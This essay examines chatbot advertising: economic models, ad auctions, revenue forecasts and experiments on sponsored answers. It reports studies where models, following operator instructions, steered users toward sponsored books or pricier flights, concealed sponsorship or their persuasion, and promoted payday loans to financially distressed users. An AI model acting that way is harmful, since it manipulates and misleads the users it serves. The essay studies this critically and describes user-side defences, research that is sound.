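R is what the ad earns if the user reads the answer, and P is the chance that the user reads an answer with an ad. F is the user's future value, which is the chance that the user stays multiplied by what the company expects to earn from someone who stays. F depends on whether the answer had an ad. A dollar in the next period is worth d dollars to the company today.

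Suppose a user who stays is worth $2.00 and the discount factor, d, is 0.95. The user has a 99% chance of staying after an ad-free answer and a 98% chance after an answer with an ad. The expected future value is then $1.98 without the ad and $1.96 with it, so the ad costs 2 cents later, or 1.9 cents in today's money. A hotel ad would earn 5 cents, and an ad beside a history question would earn 1 cent. Eighty percent of users read an answer that has an ad.

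| Question | Money from the ad now | Future value lost | Show the ad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 4.0 cents | 1.9 cents | Yes |
| History | 0.8 cents | 1.9 cents | No |
| Hotel, with a strong rival | 3.0 cents | 3.8 cents | No |

In the last row, a good rival product has drawn some users away, so only 60% read an answer with an ad. It has also made people more likely to leave, with 97% staying after an ad-free answer and 95% after one with an ad. As a result, the ad now costs more than it earns.

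The cost of producing answers matters most for a user who is about to subscribe. If free answers are expensive, the company gains by leaving out the ad and moving the user to a paid plan sooner. If subscribers are expensive to serve, it has less reason to do so. A higher subscription price also favours ad-free answers for these users. But in the model, seeing many ads also makes people more willing to pay to avoid them, so a company that sells an ad-free plan has some reason to keep its free plan annoying.

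Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 users over 20 periods. A company that always showed ads earned more at first but ended with fewer users and subscribers, and switching to ad-free answers later did not recover what it had lost. The best policy mixed answers with ads and answers without them. These results follow from the model's assumption that only ad-free answers build the good experience that leads people to subscribe. In Sahni and Zhang's search experiment, people who saw slightly more prominent ads came back more often, which suggests that a relevant ad can sometimes improve the experience.

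The claim that competition leads to fewer ads also depends on the assumption that better rivals make an ad-free answer more valuable in the long run. They could instead make each user worth less, because the user will probably leave anyway, and this gives the company a reason to earn what it can first. If a user in the last row were worth 50 cents instead of $2.00, the ad would cost just under 1 cent in future value and the company would show it.

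The model predicts that a company shows more ads the less weight it gives to the future. In early December 2026, OpenAI wanted its staff to focus on raising short-term revenue instead of adding users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026). The company plans to go public in 2027. If the report is right, ChatGPT's free users should see more ads, even if their own behaviour has not changed.

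### Selling space around the answer or inside it

Zhang and colleagues treat the answer itself as fixed. Whether that holds in practice depends partly on what the company auctions.

One approach is to write the answer first and sell ad space in or beside it. Xu and colleagues propose a system in which advertisers bid in advance on broad subjects, such as hotels or airlines. When someone asks for help planning a trip to New York, the language model writes its answer without regard to ads. The system then estimates which subject the reader has in mind at each gap between paragraphs.

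Suppose the text around one gap is 70% likely to make the reader think of flights and 30% likely to make them think of hotels. An airline has bid $1.00 for flights and $0.20 for hotels, so the gap is worth 0.7 × $1.00 + 0.3 × $0.20 = $0.76 to it. A hotel chain has bid $0.10 for flights and $1.20 for hotels, so the gap is worth 0.7 × $0.10 + 0.3 × $1.20 = $0.43 to it. The airline wins and, under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, pays $0.43, the value the hotel chain loses by not getting the gap.

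The advertisers never see the conversation, and the company can check every ad beforehand. In a test with 100,000 simulated advertisers and 100 places, a laptop ran the auction in about 1.25 seconds. Judging what the reader has in mind is harder. A GPT-5 model's ratings of how well ads fitted the text correlated at about 0.66 with the average ratings of 36 people, which is useful but far from perfect.

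The other approach lets advertisers bid to influence each word of the answer. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and picking one. In a simple version of this auction, each advertiser has its own model, and the system averages the models' probabilities, giving more weight to higher bids. For example, when the answer has reached "For a weekend in Chicago, stay at the", one hotel's model might give its own name an 80% probability, while a competitor's model gives the first hotel's name 10%. If the two hotels bid the same amount, the first hotel's name has a 45% chance of coming next. If the first hotel triples its bid, the chance rises to (3 × 80% + 10%) ÷ 4 = 62.5%.

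That auction is designed so that payment changes the recommendation, so its answers cannot be independent of advertisers. Xu and colleagues add that readers often don't recognise ads blended into a model's text, and that the model may make up facts about the product. *Sponsored Question Answering*, where advertisers bid on whole answers with ads blended in, falls between the two approaches.

ChatGPT's ads belong to the first kind. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a specially built language model works out what the user wants over several turns of conversation, runs an auction and places the winning ad. OpenAI repeated in August that ads are separate from the answers and don't influence them.

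Keeping ads separate from answers stops advertisers from buying sentences, but ads could still influence what the model writes. If a company trains its model on what keeps people in the conversation, or judges new versions partly by revenue, the model could learn to write answers that suit ads. It might write more paragraphs about hotels, or end by asking whether the user would like to compare prices. Users would find this much harder to spot than a sponsored sentence. Outsiders can test for bias towards particular advertisers by comparing answers, but to rule out this more general influence they would need to know what the company rewards its model for. OpenAI says its measures of trust have stayed strong since the ads began, but it has not published them. It also plans to let businesses reach users "in more native ways".

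People were wary before any of this began. In a small survey by Xu and colleagues in April 2025, 31 of 48 people called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and two called them acceptable. Many feared they would fail to notice hidden ads. People often say they dislike ads and then put up with them, so the survey is better evidence of what worries users than of what would make them leave.

### Revenue per query, compared with Google's

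In April 2026 the bank Barclays forecast ChatGPT's ad revenue per query, according to PPC Land. For comparison, Barclays estimated that Google search earned about 4.3 cents per query in 2025, across 5.25 trillion queries.

| Year | Forecast for ChatGPT | Share of Google's 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.2 cents | 6% |
| 2027 | 0.8 cents | 19% |
| 2028 | 1.4 cents | 33% |
| 2029 | 2.4 cents | 56% |
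| 2030 | 4.1 cents | 96% |

Actual revenue gives a similar figure for late 2026. At the pre-holiday rate of $2 billion a year, and with Barclays' estimate of about a trillion queries, ChatGPT was earning 0.2 cents per query, about a twentieth as much as Google. Part of the gap exists because only about a quarter of ChatGPT messages seek information. If only those counted as queries, ChatGPT would be earning about 0.8 cents for each.

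The 2030 forecast of 4.1 cents per query would be hard to meet. At $25 per thousand views, one ad earns 2.5 cents, so ChatGPT would have to average more than one and a half ads per reply, counting replies to non-commercial requests such as help with a poem. Google shows ads on only a fifth of its queries and earns about 21 cents on each of those. To match that, ChatGPT would need ads worth eight times as much as those sold at $25 per thousand views. One advertising manager, quoted by PPC Land, asked whether OpenAI was planning "a wall of ads".

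Ad prices could rise, though, as Google's did when more advertisers joined its auction and it got better at matching ads to queries. A ChatGPT conversation also reveals more about what someone wants than a search query of two or three words. PYMNTS found that ChatGPT's share of consumer product research rose from 2% to 30% in two years, which suggests that more of its users' questions now interest advertisers. OpenAI has told investors to expect $100 billion of ad revenue in 2030, close to Barclays' forecast of $102 billion. But OpenAI was raising money at the time, and neither projection is much help in judging what happens if Google also earns more per query.

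### If the answer leaves no reason to click

A chat product that charges advertisers per click could have a stronger form of the problem in Brin and Page's 1998 airline example, where poor search results made an ad necessary. A list of links leaves the user with some work that an ad could reduce. A complete answer may name the best vacuum cleaner, give its price and link to a shop without charging the shop, which leaves little for an ad below it to add. This may be one reason Google's AI Mode earns less than ordinary search.

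The problem will be smaller when the ad offers something the answer doesn't, such as a discount, a new product or a booking. That may be why OpenAI is keen on ads that lead to an action.

Amazon bought ads in ChatGPT in autumn 2026 while blocking OpenAI's crawlers from its site (Scanlon, 2026, *Amazon is buying ChatGPT ads while blocking OpenAI crawlers*). ChatGPT still showed Amazon's products and deals by other means, although a company that cared only about ad revenue might have been happy to leave Amazon out of its answers and collect the money. This is the reverse of the 1998 story, but it is one case, and leaving out the largest online shop would have made the answers noticeably worse.

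OpenAI's mix of revenue also gives it good reason, for now, not to make answers vaguer to earn more from ads. If ads bring in $2 billion of its $50 billion a year, a 10% rise in ad revenue would add $200 million, while a 1% loss of its other revenue would cost $480 million. Barclays expects ads to supply 36% of OpenAI's revenue by 2030. At that share, the same 10% rise would add 3.6% to total revenue, while the 1% loss would subtract about 0.6%.

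Even today the calculation protects some users better than others. Much of the non-advertising revenue comes from businesses, which would hardly notice if the free version of ChatGPT got slightly worse at recommending products. Users who see the ads pay little or nothing, so the main thing they can withhold is their attention. That gives them some power while Gemini is free and shows no ads, but they would have less if Google changed either policy.

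## Experiments on whether payment changes the answer, 2024 to 2026

Free users can stop using a chat product that favours its advertisers, but only if they notice the bias. OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Researchers have tested what happens when a sponsor influences an answer, and a few have examined the ads that ChatGPT and Google show.

People often confuse three arrangements:

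| Arrangement | Example | What the sponsor's money changes |
|---|---|---|
| A labelled ad beside an unchanged answer | Advice on Chicago hotels, with one hotel's ad in a marked box below | Only the box |
| An ad written into the answer | A sentence about that hotel in the middle of the advice, with or without a label | One passage |
| A model told to favour a sponsor | Advice that praises that hotel and finds fault with the others | Potentially every sentence |

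The most alarming results come from models that researchers told to favour a sponsor. These results may not apply to ChatGPT, which shows ads beside its answers.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. They used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The software treated a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored.

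The search page placed sponsored books at the top. One group of chatbot users saw the sponsored books first in a row of suggestions, with neutral descriptions. For the other chatbot groups, the researchers instructed the model to persuade users to pick the sponsored books. One of these groups also got a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels. For another, the researchers also told the model to hide what it was doing.

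Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of each participant's guesses that were right, averaged across all participants, with zero for anyone who had noticed no bias.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
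| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Choosing at random would give about 20%. Moving from search to chat made no clear difference on its own, but instructing the models to persuade made a very large one, and the effect was about equal across all five. The comparison probably exaggerates chat's advantage over real search ads, because this search page only moved books up the list, while advertisers write their search ads to attract clicks.

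The models nearly always praised the sponsored books and wrote about 67 more words on each than on the others. But the tactics most closely linked to the choice of a sponsored book were raising doubts about the other books and describing them flatly. The models rarely invented claims outright. They chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these links don't prove which tactics worked.

Hiding the persuasion roughly halved the detection score, but it also halved the sponsor's gain over random choice, from about 41 percentage points to 21.

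Participants could then keep their book or take $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasion created real conviction. A simpler explanation is that the sponsored books were about as suitable as the others, because the software had picked them at random from titles that matched the request. Readers would then have lost little by being steered towards one.

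When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group. Since about a third had kept their book at first, a 5-point drop means roughly one in seven of them minded the steering enough to give the book up.

The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with the warning and labels was surprisingly small and could be chance, although a drop of about 12 points is also within the margin of error. The comparison is less secure because the labelled group took part two weeks after the unlabelled one, in a separate study. The labelled group's low detection score is also hard to interpret, because some people may have noticed the labels but considered them ordinary advertising rather than bias.

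### When the sponsor's flight costs twice as much

In the book experiment, the sponsor's interests hardly conflicted with the reader's. They conflicted much more in *Ads in AI Chatbots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site that earned commission from certain airlines. The site's instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not require it. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price.

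Given the same gentle instruction, 18 of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. All three companies have since released newer models, so the range across models matters more than any one company's score.

In another test, the customer had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. When GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering, it still brought up the sponsored flight about 94% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about prices or flight times in any model's replies. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average, and left out the price in 21%. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the customer's choice, but it hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship.

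Wu and colleagues also asked models for help with maths problems while encouraging them to promote paid study services. Every model tried to solve the problems itself. Several also promoted a sponsor, but none withheld an answer so that the user would need the sponsor. Withholding an answer would have been the closest match to the airline story that Brin and Page told in 1998.

The worst results involved someone in serious financial trouble. Models had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make short, very expensive loans, when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". Claude Opus 4.5 almost never suggested one, but the other nine models in this test did at least 60% of the time.

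To see what the models were responding to, the researchers varied the customer's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted this formula:

Log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare

Here α is the model's general leaning towards the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the customer's loss and γ is the weight it gives to the site's gain. Suppose the flights cost $1,300 and $600. The extra $700 is 14% of a customer's wealth if they have $5,000 and 0.35% if they have $200,000. At a 20% commission, the site earns $260 from the expensive flight.

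Most models responded more consistently to the customer's wealth than to the commission. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated this test with GPT-3.5 and found the same pattern. Each figure is the share of 100 trials in which the model recommended the sponsored flight:

| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
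| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

The model's recommendations depended more on what the customer appeared able to afford than on the size of the commission. Its bias came from the instruction to favour certain airlines, and raising the commission twentyfold barely increased it.

### Running the test again, and asking for a table

Maier and colleagues also repeated the main experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with a range of 17% to 81%, so the tendency is not limited to the models in the original study.

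The exact percentages are less reliable because both teams used a language model to decide which flight each reply had recommended. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three different judges, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. An early version of their software measured only 4.7%, because the judge had used up its text allowance before giving a verdict.

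They then tried adding a short request to the customer's message:

| Addition to the customer's message | Sponsored rate, ten open-weight models | Sponsored rate, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
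| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

In *Just Ask for a Table*, the request for a table also told the model to choose the cheapest flight. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked nearly as well, so the title overstates the table's effect. This defence suits people who know exactly what they want, but they must also suspect that they need it. Someone looking for a good novel or a comfortable mattress has no equally simple rule to give the model.

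The company's own instructions were a weaker safeguard. Telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer cut its rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, but in the original study, the same kind of instruction usually made GPT-5.1 recommend the sponsored flight more often, sometimes in over 90% of trials. A company that wants its assistant to put customers first therefore has to test whether its instructions work.

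The second team also reported that the open-weight models promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. However, their software counted any reply containing a phrase such as "payday loan", even if the reply warned against one. They estimated from 30 replies that this inflated the count by less than 2%. That sample is too small to support the estimate, because even if none of the 30 had been a warning, the true share of warnings could be as high as about 10%. The promotion rate would still be very high after correcting for this.

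### Ads inside an otherwise unchanged answer

An ad can be added to an answer without changing the rest of it. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 258 conversations and made four versions of each answer, which differed only in where the same short ad appeared. People compared two versions at a time on six questions, such as which read more smoothly and which they preferred overall. They did this once with the ads labelled and once without, giving 18,576 judgements.

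The researchers converted the overall preferences into scores that add up to 100%. A score of 25% for every position would mean people had no preference.

| Position of the ad | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 13% | 18% |
| Early in the answer | 24% | 21% |
| Late in the answer | 35% | 25% |
| After the answer | 28% | 36% |

If people directly compared a labelled ad placed after the answer with one placed late in it, they would prefer the ad after the answer about 59% of the time, excluding ties (36 ÷ (36 + 25)). When ads were unlabelled, people preferred them to blend in near the end of the text.

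Advertisers may not lose much by accepting the labelled arrangement. Whether or not the ads were labelled, people said they would be most likely to click one placed after the answer. They also liked that position best when the ads were labelled, but preferred a different one when they were not.

Every version contained an ad, so the study doesn't show how much more people would have liked an answer without one. It also doesn't measure whether people would spot an unlabelled ad during normal use, because the participants knew they were judging ads. The book experiment came closer to testing that.

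GEM-Bench, another set of tests, scores ads within answers on qualities such as trust and whether a reader would notice them. According to *AdSteer* (2026), a language model gives these scores. Ai and colleagues tested eight leading models as judges of ad placement. Each matched the human verdict (version A, version B or a tie) about half the time or less. When the two versions swapped places, the models gave inconsistent verdicts in 31% of cases on average. GEM-Bench involves different judgments, so this doesn't invalidate its results, but its scores for noticing ads are weak evidence of whether people would notice them.

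Ordinary tests of a model's ability would not reveal much either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that telling models to include ads lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%, so a model can apparently promote products and remain almost as good at other tasks.

### How close the experiments are to real products

Companies are selling more cautious forms of advertising than most of the experiments tested. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed the companies' documentation and found that they were converging on clearly labelled ads, with ChatGPT and Copilot keeping theirs separate from the answer. In the book experiment, the closest equivalent was the chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and it had little effect on people's choices.

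Copilot and Google's AI Mode are a little closer to the setup of the persuasion experiments when they introduce ads in words that fit the conversation. A shop or travel site that runs its own assistant is closer still, because it earns money from particular sales and writes the assistant's instructions. Such a company could easily tilt the advice, since most models in the flight experiments did so after one suggestion in instructions that customers never see.

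Ads can also reach a model through the outside tools it uses. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures services that supply ads this way. The user may see only the model's recommendation, so a label on the original ad would help only if the model included that label in its answer.

Labels work best when the ad is separate from the answer and readers can skip it. They are much less effective when the answer itself promotes a product. In the book experiment, the labels marked the sponsored books but not the passages where the model cast doubt on the others. Readers who know which product is sponsored still don't know how the comparison would have read without the payment.

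### Audits of live ads

The published audits did not compare ChatGPT's answers to the same questions with and without ads, which would have been a direct test of OpenAI's promise.

The largest experiment comes from SE Ranking, which sells tools for tracking search results and AI answers. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports that the company put 50,006 commercial questions to ChatGPT and recorded 12,974 ads, all below the answer. The answer cited the advertiser's website in only 3.63% of these cases and mentioned its brand in 4.44%. In Google's AI Mode, answers cited the advertiser's website in 11.53% of cases.

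These figures make it unlikely that buying an ad normally gets a company into ChatGPT's answer. The higher figure for AI Mode isn't evidence that Google sells places in its answers. A well-chosen ad often comes from a company that a good answer would mention anyway, and about one in seven ChatGPT ads had no real connection to the question. One question about a newspaper subscription produced an ad for a Texas electricity supplier.

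A low figure could also hide the opposite problem, in which a chat company leaves businesses out of its answers to make them buy ads. Their names would then be missing from the text above those ads too. The audit gives no reason to think OpenAI does this, but it couldn't have detected it.

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses an audit of who sees ads. The researchers created 91 simulated users with different incomes and ethnic backgrounds and collected 3,602 ads, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The ads were clearly separate from the answers. Accounts representing poorer users saw more ads. The odds of getting an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of local household income, which would compound to a fall of about 64% over a $50,000 difference.

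The audit doesn't explain this pattern or show that the ads affected any answers. But it suggests that poorer users, who are the least able to pay for an ad-free plan, would be more exposed if ads began to make answers worse.

*ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, by the marketing firm Seer Interactive, traces changes in the visibility of the firm's clients in ChatGPT back to 1 December 2025. The timing alone is very weak evidence that advertising was the cause, because companies change their models and search systems for many reasons and ChatGPT showed no ads until February 2026.

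Researchers could run a better test, because OpenAI lets free users turn off ads in return for fewer messages a day. They could take a set of identical accounts, turn off ads for a randomly chosen half, and ask every account the same questions. Suppose ChatGPT names a certain hotel chain in 10% of answers without ads. If ads raised this to 20%, about 200 answers from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. If ads raised it only to 11%, the researchers would need about 15,000 answers from each group. A large audit could collect that many, but occasional checks by users would miss such a small bias.

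Even this test would not detect the slower influence of training a model for engagement or ad revenue, because accounts with and without ads would get the same altered model. Comparing ChatGPT with an ad-free product such as Claude wouldn't isolate this influence either, because the two differ in many other ways.

None of the published audits can rule out such influences. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users can't check for a subtle commercial bias without access to the training data or the fine-tuning process. The public learned how Google adjusted its ad prices only when a trial revealed its internal documents, and no comparable public record exists for ChatGPT.
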